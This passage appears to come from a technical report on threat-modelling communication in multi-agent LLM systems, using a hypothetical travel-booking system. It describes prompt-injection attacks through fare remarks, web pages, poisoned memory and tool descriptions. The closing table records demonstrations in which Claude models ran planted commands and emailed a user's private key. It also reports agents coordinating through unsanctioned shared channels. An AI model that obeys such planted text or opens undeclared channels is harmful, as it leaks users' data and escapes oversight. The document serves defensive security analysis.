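- interaction state: whether anything persists between exchanges;
- discovery mechanism: how the parties find each other;
- schema flexibility: whether message formats are set in advance or open to negotiation.

All the agent-to-agent protocols in the sample combined hybrid payloads with session-long state. Most of the nine supported several predefined schemas, and two could negotiate a schema at run time. Decentralised discovery was rare. Sander and colleagues expect short-term pressure towards protocols that serve both agents and tools, but because of the trilemma they doubt that one protocol will eventually dominate. They think a layered stack of several is more likely.

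These patterns come from nine cases, and "all" refers to only some of the nine. The taxonomy was made for choosing a protocol and is useful for that. It is less useful for judging how strict a protocol is, because none of its five dimensions covers whether the protocol restricts who may send what next, or whether an acceptance binds anyone. Its entry conditions also exclude private protocols that companies write for their own agents, which an analyst of such a company's system must include. Sander and colleagues list privacy and policy enforcement among the open gaps.

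An earlier survey of agent protocols used the word loosely enough to include CrowdES, which Kong and colleagues rejected. CrowdES generates the movements of a simulated crowd, with one part placing people in a scene and another moving them. It fails even the networking definition because it contains no agreement between two parties about how to exchange messages. Yet Kong and colleagues kept two protocols that were not designed for language-model agents, including PXP, the scheme for experts and agents to dispute each other's predictions.

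The two decisions are consistent because they answer different questions. PXP has rules for taking turns, so it is clearly a protocol, whatever kind of agent uses it. CrowdES has agents of a sort but no protocol. For a security analysis, it seems right to look for a protocol rather than a particular kind of agent, since a system can use an old protocol with a new model and will then have the protocol's weaknesses.

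Protocol names can also be ambiguous. "ACP" can stand for the Agent Communication Protocol, which, according to IBM's guide, came from the company's BeeAI project before moving to the Linux Foundation. Yuan and colleagues attribute a protocol of that name to AgentUnion, and they also use "ACP" for agent communication protocols in general. "ACP" can also stand for the Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to code editors.

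A firewall rule that allows "ACP" could therefore permit very different things. With the BeeAI protocol, a client sends requests over HTTP to a server that hosts one or more agents. The Agent Client Protocol documentation, which includes *Prompt Lifecycle*, has chapters on file access and terminals, so the rule might also cover an agent's access to a programmer's own machine. Specifying the protocol's full name, publisher and version is tedious but removes the ambiguity.

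The word "protocol" also covers projects that specify almost nothing about the conversation itself. The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* describes a planned standard for personal agents that shop or ask for refunds on a customer's behalf. It governs how an agent signs in, whether it has read-only or write access, and how a session carries over from one channel to another. Each company chooses whether the agent works through web pages, an MCP interface or the company's own agent. These rules are valuable for security, perhaps more so than a message format. But the partners had not yet published version 0.1 of the specification, so an analyst couldn't check a system against it.

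### The IETF vote of July 2026

The IETF ran into the same disagreement when it considered a working group on agent communication protocols, known as agentproto. It held a session in Vienna on 23 July 2026 to decide whether to form one. IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026), the slides for the session, contain the draft charter and most of the questions put to the room. IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) give the results of the show of hands:

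| Question, in short | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope in the charter correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a group form, with a charter based on this draft? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
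| Would you help write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

About three quarters of those who took a side wanted a working group, but about three quarters also rejected its scope. These votes are compatible because the vote on forming a group was about a charter *based on* the draft, which left room to change it. Laurent Ciavaglia, one of the proponents, warned at the end that people shouldn't confuse "is it correct" with "is it complete". A "no" on scope could have come from someone who wanted either more or less in the charter.

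In January, according to Raggett's post on a W3C mailing list, the proponents wanted a framework document, a session protocol, and a protocol for collaboration between agents that would probably use A2A as its baseline. The July charter dropped the collaboration protocol, kept the other two, and added documents on use cases and requirements. The new session layer would sit beneath MCP and A2A, whereas the ninth-layer proposal adds a layer above them.

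The proponents gave the example of a traveller who, halfway through arranging a business trip, says "cancel the hotel, keep the flight". In the Lisbon system, A0 would have to stop A2, and A2 would have to stop whatever it had started with a hotel, while A1 carried on. The proponents argued that no existing web protocol handles this well. HTTP keeps no session, for instance, and WebSocket can't close part of a connection.

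Several participants doubted that this was a job for a protocol. Richard Barnes thought it looked like a problem for applications, and noted that the established internet protocols he had in mind, such as HTTP and the email protocol, cannot pause and resume. Mark Nottingham asked why building context management into the protocol would be better than leaving it to the programs at each end. Parisa Foroughi pointed out that A2A already has an identifier shared by agents working towards the same objective.

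Others accepted the problem but wanted to define it differently. Instead of a session layer, Ted Hardie proposed a protocol for passing context across trust boundaries. Brian Trammell wanted the smallest set of new building blocks that would work, and worried that the term "context propagation" would confuse AI researchers. Stephen Farrell said that the authorisation information agents would have to pass along is very complicated, and that nobody had yet shown it could be handled safely.

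The charter's exclusions may be its most informative part for a security analyst. The group would not standardise how agents behave, decide or plan, and it would not address their "behavioral security", although a protocol-level request for the user's confirmation would be in scope. Altanai Bisht objected to excluding behavioural security outright, and argued that a protocol could at least carry signals that help applications detect misuse. Under the draft charter, a fare remark that misleads A1 would be outside the group's scope until A1 tried to do something that U had to confirm.

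The last row of the table also matters, because a protocol that few systems use protects few systems. More than three times as many people offered to write or review documents as offered to implement the result. This is weak evidence about eventual adoption, since some of the people in the room were presumably not in a position to implement anything.

None of the votes was binding. The chairs took the results and the dispute over scope to the mailing list and invited changes to the charter. On 23 August, the minutes on the IETF's site were still a draft for the chairs to review.

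### What security needs from a protocol

An analyst doesn't have to decide which of these count as protocols. Under the working definition, an exchange is communication whether or not a protocol governs it, so it stays on the list of exchanges however loose its rules are. The analyst needs to know how much a given set of rules helps to detect or prevent misuse.

To check whether a system has a protocol, an analyst can ask the developers for an example of a well-formed message that would break it. In the contract net, one example is an acceptance with no proposal before it. If nobody can think of an example, the developers have a message format, which is worth having but will stop only malformed messages.

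The follow-up is who would notice. A program that sees only the messages should be able to detect the violation, because a rule that depends on a model's judgement can fail along with the model. Applied to the cases above, this gives roughly the following:

| Rules | What a program could catch | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| "Always check the price first", in A2's prompt | Nothing | Any booking that A2's model decides to make |
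| MCP | Malformed calls; responses that match no request | A booking at a price nobody quoted |
| A2A | Malformed messages; attempts to restart a finished task | The same booking |
| Contract net | An acceptance without a proposal | A higher charge after the acceptance |
| Commitments | The higher charge, if the program can see payments | A promise too vague to check |
| Information-based rules | An acceptance at a price that differs from the quote | An instruction in a free-text field |
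| An Agora document | Whatever the document states precisely | Whatever it leaves to the models |

The strict rules are not worth the effort on every link. T3 only fetches web pages, so enforcing a message order there would achieve little. The rules make the most sense where a message spends money, releases personal data or passes on permission to act. On those links, the analyst should require a written specification with a version number, a statement of who is bound by each message, and a program outside the model that rejects messages the rules don't allow.

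If a team is too loose about what counts as a protocol, its compliance reports will look excellent, but an attack will turn up in which A2 booked the wrong hotel at the wrong price even though every message passed validation. Another sign is that two teams claim to support the same protocol but their agents can't complete a booking together, because the part they needed to agree on was in each team's prompts.

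A definition that is too strict causes different problems. If only something like a contract net counts as a protocol, most links in the inventory will be listed as "none", including those that use MCP, and reviewers may then skip the checks on format and identity that MCP makes possible. Strict rules can also push content elsewhere. Suppose A1 needs to ask whether a stopover is acceptable and the approved protocol has no message for questions. Its developers will probably let it put the question in a "comments" field or in the shared notes file S. Once the comments fields fill with requests and answers, the protocol's rules no longer cover the agents' main conversation.

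## Finding channels that nobody declared

A design document would probably list a comments field as part of a booking form and the notes file S as storage, not as communication. If agents use them to pass each other questions, both are undeclared channels, and an analyst who works only from the declared links won't find them.

Computer scientists were working on this problem long before language models, and several of their ideas apply to agents with little change.

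### Legitimate, storage and covert channels

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a program that belongs to someone else. The program might do its job correctly and also leak the data to its owner. A customer who gets wrong results at least has evidence of a fault, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel:

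| Kind | Meaning | Lampson's example | In the Lisbon system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Anything the program can write and an outside program can read, then or later | A temporary file | The notes file S |
| Legitimate | An output that the program has good reason to produce | The bill, whose amount can depend on the data | A1's list of flights, which can contain more than flights |
| Covert | Something "not intended for information transfer at all" | The program's effect on the load of the machine | Delays that A1 causes for A2, if they share a machine |

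All but two of Lampson's examples involve storage. Storage is probably the most important kind of channel for agents too, because a file can hold whole sentences that a model can act on.

Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, describe legitimate channels as "declared outputs". But declaring an output specifies only which path is allowed, not what information may travel along it. A1's list of flights could include U's budget, and the link would still match the design.

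Later writers changed the meaning of "covert channel" to include storage channels as well as timing channels, which carry information in the timing of events. A requirement to "prevent covert channels" therefore covers S in the modern sense but not in Lampson's, so it is safer for the requirement to name the file.

Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, in which the program calls no other program. He considered this impractical, and it would leave A1 unable to search for flights. His next, more useful rule is that if a confined program calls another program that the customer doesn't trust, the second program must be confined too. Restricting A1 achieves little if T1 can pass A1's queries to anyone.

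He also doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. An analyst therefore can't promise that a list of channels is complete, even if it was compiled carefully.

### Noninterference

Another approach starts with what a party can observe, instead of the paths that lead to it. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer did this in 1982 with a property called noninterference. In the usual example, a high-level party handles secrets and a low-level observer has no right to learn them. The system is secure if removing all the high-level party's inputs changes nothing the observer sees.

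Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, writes the condition in a form that is equivalent to this one for an observer L:

output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, L)), a)

Here s₀ is the system's starting state and α is a sequence of actions by any of the parties. The function *run* gives the state after those actions. The function *purge* deletes from α every action by a party that must not influence L. The symbol a is an action by L, such as opening a file, and *output* is what L gets back. The equation has to hold for every α and every a.

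Suppose A3 should not influence A2's choice of hotel. A1 writes a landing time in the file S, A3 adds a line about a noisy street, and A2 opens it. A2 sees two lines, but if we delete A3's action and rerun the sequence, A2 sees only one. The two sides of the equation differ, so A3 interferes with A2. We can establish this without deciding whether the line was a message or whether A3 meant it for A2.

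This is an advantage over access rules. Rushby points out that a system can satisfy an access-control policy as written and still be obviously insecure. In the example, A3 follows the rule "A3 may not send messages to A2" because it only wrote to a file.

The formula also works for attacks from outside. The analyst treats the outsider as the party whose inputs *purge* removes, and the agent as the observer. If removing the outsider's text changes what the agent observes, the outsider has a channel to the agent.

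But strict noninterference forbids too much. The fare service X needs travel dates to quote fares, so U's calendar has to influence what X sees. Rushby's report covers policies that allow information to flow only through a chosen intermediary. His example is an encryption controller, in which messages may reach the network only through the encryption device or through a bypass for their headers. In the Lisbon system, the policy might let the calendar influence X only through A0, which picks out the dates. The designers still have to specify separately what A0 may disclose.

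The formula also assumes that the same inputs always produce the same output. Language models usually generate their tokens partly at random, so one changed answer proves little. An analyst can run the system many times with and without the outsider's text and compare how often each outcome occurs, but this gives evidence, not proof.

Proof is more realistic for the ordinary software around the model. Goguen and Meseguer's "unwinding theorem" reduces the problem to conditions on single steps. One condition is that when a party that must not influence L acts, L's view of the system stays the same. A team might prove this about a file server that keeps two agents' folders separate, but nobody could currently prove it about a model that has read both folders.

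### Traces in a shared environment

The biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the word "stigmergy" in 1959 to explain how termites build nests without a plan or a leader. In stigmergy, one agent's work leaves a trace in the environment that stimulates further work by the same agent or another (Heylighen, 2016, *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I*). For instance, an ant that has found food leaves a scent on its way home, and other ants follow the scent.

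According to *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026), Heylighen's account has four components. In the Lisbon system, they could be:

- an agent that acts: A1;
- a medium in which traces last: S;
- the trace: A1's note about the landing time;
- a rule that links the trace to later actions: an instruction that A2 should read S before it chooses a hotel.

Removing any of the last three would close this channel. The rule is the easiest to overlook because it may be a single line in A2's prompt that has nothing to do with A1.

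*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories, annotations and task queues as places where language-model agents coordinate in this way. The trace doesn't have to be text. If A2 reserves the last room in a hotel, another customer's agent will find the hotel full and book elsewhere. A2 has then influenced an agent it knows nothing about by completing its own task.

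Whether any of this counts as communication is partly a matter of taste. Heylighen's essay *Stigmergy* presents stigmergy as a way to coordinate *without* communication between individuals, which is a natural way to describe what termites do. A security analyst can accept that usage and still list S, because the note affects which hotel A2 books either way.

### The sender test and the receiver test

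Researchers who train agents to invent their own signals needed a way to tell whether the agents were really communicating. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, separate two conditions. "Positive signaling" means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. "Positive listening" means that some message from another agent would change what the receiver does. I(m; o) > 0 is one way to express the sender's condition, where I is the mutual information between the message m and the observation o. Lowe and colleagues write the receiver's condition as

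‖π(o, m) − π(o, 0)‖ > 0

where π is the receiver's behaviour, given what it observes and either the message m or an empty message.

A pair of agents can pass the sender test and fail the receiver test. Suppose A1 writes "late" or "early" in S on each of 100 trips to show when the flight lands, and sometimes gets it wrong:

| | A1 writes "late" | A1 writes "early" | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight lands late | 45 | 5 | 50 |
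| Flight lands early | 5 | 45 | 50 |

The notes clearly depend on the flights. The mutual information is

2 × 0.45 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 2 × 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.53 bits

It would be 0 if the notes had nothing to do with the flights and 1 if they were always right. A1 passes the sender test.

Suppose A0 also puts the correct landing time in its order to A2, and A2 books a hotel with an all-night reception whenever the order mentions a late landing. A2's bookings will then match A1's notes on 90 of the 100 trips, so the logs will look as though A2 uses the notes. To check, the analyst runs A2 on all 100 trips twice more with the same orders from A0, setting every note to "late" the first time and "early" the second. A2 books the all-night hotels on the same 50 trips both times, so the notes don't affect its bookings and it fails the receiver test. The bookings matched the notes only because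 both depended on the landing time.

The comparison has to be made case by case. Lowe and colleagues describe a game in which the receiver responds to every message, but the best response depends on the payoffs. A measure that averages over all the games would be zero, even though the receiver responds to the messages.

Their own agents showed the same mismatch as A1 and A2. Pairs of agents learned to play simple games with random payoffs, and each could send a symbol before acting. In the smallest games, a measure of how well a symbol predicted its sender's next action was 0.202. It was still 0.198 when the researchers replaced every symbol with a random one before the other agent saw it, so usefulness can't explain why the signals developed. In 89.3% of the smallest games, changing the symbol had almost no effect on the other agent's action. The signals seem to have been a by-product of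 using one network to choose both symbols and actions, because the relationship between the two nearly disappeared when separate networks chose them.

These were small networks, not language models, so the numbers don't apply to today's agents. But with today's agents too, a log of informative notes, or even of notes that match what another agent did next, isn't enough to show that the notes had any influence.

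*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) similarly says that signalling can't guarantee communication, because the receiver may ignore the signal. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey, uses a weaker test for listening, under which a receiver that actively processes a message and then rejects it has still listened. In security analysis, this test works well for recording near misses, such as a planted instruction that A1 reads but refuses to follow.

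The sender test and the receiver test matter for different attacks. An attacker can plant the same sentence on a page for every visitor. The sentence fails the sender test because it doesn't vary with anything the attacker observes, but it is dangerous if it passes the receiver test. A leak can be harmful even if it passes only the sender test. If A1's searches depend on private entries in U's calendar, and X can see the searches, U has lost some privacy even if X never reacts.

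An analyst running the receiver test should try notes that a hostile author might write as well as harmless ones. Lowe and colleagues' condition is met if *any* possible message would change the receiver's behaviour, so a channel can meet it even when harmless notes have no effect.

### Web pages, files and memory

An outsider who edits a public web page can influence an agent without knowing that the agent exists. *A Survey on the Unique Security of Autonomous and Collaborative LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that watches a company's network for attacks. An attacker puts text on their own web server saying that some unusual traffic is part of an authorised test. The agent treats this as true, and its report conceals the attack. A system diagram would show the agent only inspecting traffic, which few designers would call receiving a message.

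A shared file such as S is less safe than it looks. Only the system's own agents can write to it, but they can copy outside text into it, as with the fare remark.

Memory lets an agent act on a message some time after reading it. In another of the survey's examples, an attacker publishes a plausible but false report that links one of the company's own servers to criminals. An agent saves the claim in its long-term memory and later blocks the server's ordinary traffic. Lampson's definition of a storage channel already allowed for information to be read later.

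The survey classifies each attack by where it begins or does most of its damage, though it notes that one attack can pass through several parts of a system. This is reasonable for sorting attacks, but an analyst listing channels should record every place where the attack's text was held along the way, since the designers could have caught it at any of them.

### A public forum for agents

Moltbook is a public forum where agents post, comment and vote. It should be a good place to observe agents influencing each other, but researchers have reached rather different conclusions.

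*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) studied the forum when it had about 2.6 million agents. It found a lot of activity but little sign that this changed the agents, which largely ignored feedback and didn't adapt to the agents they interacted with. Li and colleagues call this pattern "interaction without influence". Under the two tests, the agents sent many signals but did little listening.

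*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found more influence. Agents posted more after their posts received many upvotes, and hostile posts early in a thread increased the conflict in later replies. The two studies' results may be compatible, because an agent can reply angrily to an angry post without changing what it writes about over the following weeks.

Both are observational studies of the forum, so neither provides the controlled comparison that the receiver test needs. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) warns that links between replies show association, not causal intent. For example, two agents might both sound hostile because the subject attracts hostility.

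*Mind Viruses* (2026) examined an attempt to start a chain of posts on Moltbook by asking agents to repost a message. Some agents did, but seven accounts that posted at matching rates produced most of the traffic, and the other agents stopped reposting when those seven stopped. There was no evidence that the message had spread from the agents that reposted it to any others.

One person probably controlled all the synchronised accounts. Li and colleagues describe Moltbook as having no human users in the interaction loop, but a person can still direct what an account posts. An analyst should therefore treat the forum's posts as content from unknown outsiders. The low average influence isn't very reassuring, since an attacker may need to influence only one agent that has permission to spend money.

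### Agents that didn't know about each other

Agents can communicate through channels that nobody gave them, so designers may wrongly assume that they are isolated. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board the month before.

In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) studied the general question in a controlled setting. In each run, four agents received short arithmetic tasks and a store in which they could list, read and write entries. The prompts described the store as a workspace for each agent's own results and never mentioned other agents.

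Two of the four tasks were halves of one problem. In one run, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and another had to add up the digits of 659838, which gives 39. Both had to report the product, 1,326, but neither had the other's number. The other two agents could solve their tasks alone.

Abrahamsson and colleagues tested nine models from three providers, with 50 runs for each condition. A second researcher in the group then rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol, without access to the original system or its results.

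With a shared store, both agents in the pair gave the correct answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other. When each agent had a private store with an identical interface, both were correct in 0 of 50 runs in each version. This comparison is close to the one in the noninterference formula, because it removes what the other agents wrote and leaves everything else the same. A difference this large is hard to explain except by the shared store.

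An ordinary sentence in the prompt, "check your workspace again before submitting", had almost as much effect. gpt-6-astra's agents read each other's entries in all 50 runs with this instruction and in 1 of 50 without it, and again both versions agreed. Without the instruction, the agents looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, and had no reason to look again after a partner wrote to it. A designer who added that sentence to make agents more careful would also open a channel between them.

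Models differed greatly in whether they wrote down an intermediate result. When another agent's entry was visible, though, agents read it in 493 of 501 runs.

Reading an entry didn't always change an agent's answer. In one run, two agents with separate tasks happened to save their answers under the same name. One of them read the other's answer, 77, noted that it was incorrect and submitted its own answer, 52. A monitor that counted reads would still have recorded an exchange.

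The setting made coordination fairly easy. The task gave each agent in the pair the name of the value it lacked, so the right entry was simple to recognise. A long notes file would be harder to use. One model's rate was 28 points lower in the rebuilt version, so the exact rates are less reliable than the overall pattern. The experiment also doesn't show that the agents intended to communicate, since they may have treated the entries as their own earlier work. Their intent hardly matters for the security of a real system, because the information crossed from one agent to another either way. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend that developers treat shared state as a communication channel, keep agents' entries separate and log them.

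### Listing the paths

In 1983, Richard Kemmerer published a method that suits this job, the shared resource matrix. The analyst lists everything that more than one party might affect or observe, and records which parties can change each thing and which can observe it. Anything that one party can change and another can observe is a possible channel. For paths from A1 to A2, part of the matrix might be:

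| Resource | Can A1 change it? | Can A2 observe it? | Possible channel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes file S | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| U's calendar | No, only A0 has access | No | No |
| Rooms on sale | No, A1 can't book hotels | Yes, through T2 | No |
| Speed of a machine that both use | Yes, by working harder | Perhaps, through delays | Perhaps |

The list of resources should come from the running system as well as the design diagram, because developers add resources without updating the diagram. Logs, temporary folders, search indexes and shared accounts are easy to forget, as are tool descriptions and any hidden states that one model copies to another. The matrix also needs a column for outsiders, because anything they can change and an agent reads is a channel, even if no second agent is involved.

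The analyst then has to follow chains across the rows of the matrix, because each row can look harmless on its own. A1 may have no direct path to a public website, but if A1 can write to S, and A3 reads S and posts reviews, A1's text can end up in public.

A possible channel may carry nothing in practice, so the next step is to test the ones that could do damage. A good test is to replace a file's content with something equally plausible and see whether the agent's work gets worse. Another is to give the agent a private store of the same kind, as Abrahamsson and colleagues did. Emptying the file can mislead because, as Lowe and colleagues warn, a neural network may fail on an unusual input even if the missing message contained nothing useful.

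Some channels will still be missing from the list. The clearest sign is that an agent uses a fact that appears in none of its recorded inputs. If A2 requests a late check-in and its log contains no landing time, either the request was a guess or the information reached A2 through an unrecorded channel. Another sign is that changing one agent's prompt alters the behaviour of an agent that supposedly has no connection to it.

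### The objection that everything becomes communication

The obvious objection to this search is that it has no natural end. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* summarises Heylighen's position as covering any system in which agents modify a shared environment and the modifications guide later behaviour. That includes termite mounds, wikis and code repositories. Even two agents that use the same power supply affect each other slightly. If all of these count as communication, the word no longer helps an analyst decide what to examine. A list of ten thousand channels may also protect a system less well than a list of 20, because people are more likely to read the shorter one.

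The reply is that a wide definition can have a cut-off, which the analyst can base on capacity, effect or control.

**Capacity** is how much information a channel can carry. Lampson suggested limiting it as an easier alternative to closing covert channels, and thought that restricting the form of a bill could reduce the leak through it to a few bits or tens of bits. If a field accepts one of eight values, each use carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Limiting capacity works well for protecting large amounts of data, such as U's whole calendar. But the limit has to cover all uses together, because a nine-digit passport number is only about 30 bits, which ten uses of that field could carry.

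A channel's capacity is a poor measure of its influence, since even a single bit can approve a payment. In the experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues, each agent needed a number from its partner that held fewer than seven bits. The agents never succeeded without sharing these numbers and almost always succeeded when they shared them.

The receiver test measures **effect**. As with messages, only changes in the agent's actions count, not changes in its wording. Effect is closest to what a security team cares about, but measuring it takes a lot of resources, and the result applies only to the models, prompts and content that the team tested.

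**Control** concerns who can determine the content. A file that only the designers can write to can come off the list, while a page that anyone can edit stays on. Control is usually the easiest of the three to check because the analyst can often read it from permissions, but permissions don't show whether a writer is repeating someone else's words. The agents in the experiment also exchanged information with no outsider involved, so if the designers want two agents to be independent, the analyst has to treat each as an outsider to the other.

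For planted instructions, it makes sense to test for control first, because that shortens the list quickly, and then test the remaining channels for effect. For confidential data, the analyst should test for capacity instead of effect, because a leak does harm even if it changes nothing inside the system. In both cases, the analyst should record why they removed a channel from the list and check again when the model or prompt changes. In the experiment, adding or removing one sentence about checking a workspace would have changed the answer.

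## Turning the definition into a threat model

A list of channels shows where content can travel, but a team also needs a threat model, which states what it wants to protect, who might attack and through which channels. U would probably want to protect the calendar, the budget and the accuracy of the travel plan. The attackers and channels in the model depend on the earlier decisions about parties, messages, protocols and channels, so anything those decisions leave out will also be missing from the threat model.

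### From a list to a record

An analyst can build the threat model in this order:

1. List the parties, including people who only write text that others pass on. The Lisbon system has 11 named parts, but whoever writes the remarks on X's fares isn't among them.
2. List the channels between the parties, in both directions. If the definition of communication excludes plain files, S drops out here.
3. Name the sender of each item, meaning its author as well as the program that delivered it. A team that counts T1's whole result as one message will record one sender, and the author of the remark disappears behind T1.
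4. Give each item a trust level, based on whose authority it carries.
5. Assign the layer at which a fault would do the most damage: data transmission, interaction rules or interpretation. A team that thinks of a protocol as a message format will tend to overlook interpretation.
6. Place an attacker wherever an outsider could act.
7. Check for gaps, such as a tool with no recorded source for its data.

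Part of the resulting record might look like this:

| Content | Delivered by | Possible authors | Trust level | Layer to examine first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a trip | U | U, or the author of anything U pasted in | May instruct A0 | Interpretation |
| "Find a flight on Friday" | A0 | A0, acting for U | May instruct A1 within the task | Interaction rules |
| Fares | T1 | X and T1's operator | Data, to compare with a second source before paying | Data transmission |
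| Fare remark | T1 | Unknown | Data, never an instruction | Interpretation |
| Note about the landing time | S | A1, or anyone whose words A1 copied | Data, never an instruction | Interpretation |

The trust column is clearer if it records separately whether an author may give instructions and whether anyone has checked the author's facts. The labels "trusted" and "untrusted" don't distinguish between the two. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) sketches a scheme in which the system prompt is trusted, retrieved documents are semi-trusted, and user input and most tool responses are untrusted. A tool call breaks the rules if its arguments come from an untrusted source and no sanitiser has processed them. The scheme was untested when it appeared. It suits a company that wants to protect its service from its own users. In the Lisbon system, however, it would label U's travel dates untrusted, even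 though U is the one person whose wishes the agents should carry out.

The gap check shows that the Lisbon system is missing some links. T3 fetches web pages, but none of the 13 links leads to a website. T2 must also get its hotel data from somewhere. The diagram includes X only because the example needed one outside service, and a real team would have to add the others. The counts later in this section use the original 13 links so that they can be compared.

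Some published procedures also use "layer" in a different sense. Cloud Security Alliance's *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* divides an agent system into seven layers. The first three are the model, the data, and the software frameworks, where it places A2A. These layers are parts of a system, whereas the layers in the record are levels of a single exchange. In MAESTRO, the notes in S would presumably belong to the data layer and A1's A2A replies to the framework layer, even if both contained the same sentence. This division helps when different teams maintain the storage and the agents, but it makes one piece of text harder to follow through the system, because the text changes layer each time it moves.

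### Where the attacker stands

An attacker can be on the network between two parties, be one of the parties (a counterparty), or write content that an honest party delivers. The same attacker may hold more than one of these positions, but each calls for different defences.

The standard model of an attacker on the network comes from a 1983 paper by Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao. The Dolev-Yao attacker controls the network completely and, as *AgentRFC* (2026) summarises it, can intercept, modify, replay and inject messages. The attacker can't break encryption, however. If {m}ₖ is the message m encrypted with the key k, the attacker's abilities include these two rules:

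m, k ⊢ {m}ₖ

{m}ₖ, k ⊢ m

The symbol ⊢ means that someone who has everything on the left can work out what is on the right. An attacker who has the key can encrypt and decrypt, while one who doesn't can only store, block or resend {m}ₖ. An analyst can then ask whether any sequence of such steps would reveal a secret or make one party accept a forged message. For some protocols, a program can search for an answer.

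Against this attacker, the usual protections work well. If A0 encrypts and authenticates its order to A1 and includes a number it never reuses, an outsider can't read the order, change it or get A1 to carry it out twice. The outsider can still delay the order or notice that A0 contacts a flight agent every Monday.

Dolev and Yao also let the attacker be an ordinary user of the network, who can start conversations and receive replies, so their model covers part of the counterparty position. A dishonest hotel agent can have a valid key and sign a false price. Authentication will prove which company lied, which is useful in a dispute, but it won't prevent the lie. Encryption also doesn't control what a counterparty learns. Kong and colleagues note that end-to-end encryption can keep outsiders from listening but can't stop agents from accidentally leaking private information to each other. They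 recommend permission tags, so that an agent with low-level permissions can't obtain sensitive data from the others.

*AgentRFC* extends the Dolev-Yao attacker with three threats specific to language models. Two concern counterparties. In capability inflation, someone forges or exaggerates a tool declaration or an Agent Card. In delegation amplification, an agent passes on more permission than it received. In the third threat, prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in the content an agent reads.

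In the Lisbon system, this last attacker could be the author of the fare remark, even if X and T1 are both honest and every link is encrypted. As *MCP-38* (2026) points out, such an attacker never has to touch the application's code.

Encryption and authentication don't settle this case because A1 doesn't fit the Dolev-Yao assumption that each honest party is a fixed program, which waits for a certain kind of message and then sends the next one. A message can deceive such a party about a fact but can't give it a new program. A1's next action, however, depends on how its model reads the text. A1's program correctly accepts T1's signature on the fares, because T1 did send exactly those words, but the signature can't show whether the author of one sentence had any right to instruct A1. Encryption can even help the attacker slightly by hiding the remark from a filter placed between T1 and A1.

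The threat model has to include the possibility that A1's model takes data for instructions, because no known change to the model would reliably prevent it. A badly written database application has this weakness too, but programmers can fix the application instead of changing the threat model. *AgentRFC* points out that the "parser" of a planted instruction is a language model, whose behaviour is probabilistic.

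| Position | Example | What encryption and authentication achieve | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the network | Someone between A0 and A1 | They prevent reading and forgery | Delay, blocking and patterns of traffic |
| Counterparty | The operator of T1 | They show who the counterparty is | False statements and misuse of data |
| Inside the content | The author of the fare remark | They deliver the remark intact | The model may obey it |

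The draft on multi-agent security submitted to the IETF similarly describes current internet security mechanisms as mainly protecting channels and endpoints. It lists the integrity of an agent's context and trust in intermediaries among the problems these mechanisms don't fully address.

### One risk from each class

The nine cells by Kong and colleagues, three classes of counterparty by three layers, are useful for matching risks to defences. Here is one risk from each class in their July 2025 text, placed at the layer where the fault seems to lie:

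| Class | Risk | Layer | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-agent | Jailbreak prompt | Semantic interpretation | A valid request arrives intact, and the model sets aside its safety training |
| Agent-agent | Man-in-the-middle attack | Data transmission | Someone between two agents reads or alters what they exchange |
| Agent-environment | One tool's output becomes another tool's input without a check | Interaction protocols | No rule requires a check between the two calls |

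The last placement is debatable. If a program copies the output straight into the next call, the missing check is a fault in the interaction rules. If A1's model reads the output and decides what to put in the next call, the fault may be in interpretation. The placement tends to determine the defence. A team that places the risk under interaction rules will probably write a schema for the second call, while one that places it under interpretation will limit what A1 may do after reading outside text. When the cause is unclear, the analyst can list the risk in both cells.

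An empty cell could mean that nobody found a risk or that nobody looked, so the analyst should write down which.

### Five demonstrations on MCP and A2A

Kong and colleagues also carried out attacks themselves, four over MCP and one over A2A. They chose MCP mainly because it was the most popular protocol, and A2A because interest in it was growing quickly.

| Demonstration | System | What the researchers supplied | Outcome | Attacker's position |
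|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the official MCP file server | A harmful request | Claude opened a command shell on the machine without authentication | Counterparty, as the user |
| Poisoned document | Claude Opus 4 with a document database and a terminal tool | A document with a planted instruction | Claude ran the planted command | Inside the content |
| Poisoned tool description | Claude Sonnet 4 with file and email servers | An altered description of a file tool | Claude emailed the user's private login key to the attacker's address | Counterparty, as the tool's supplier |
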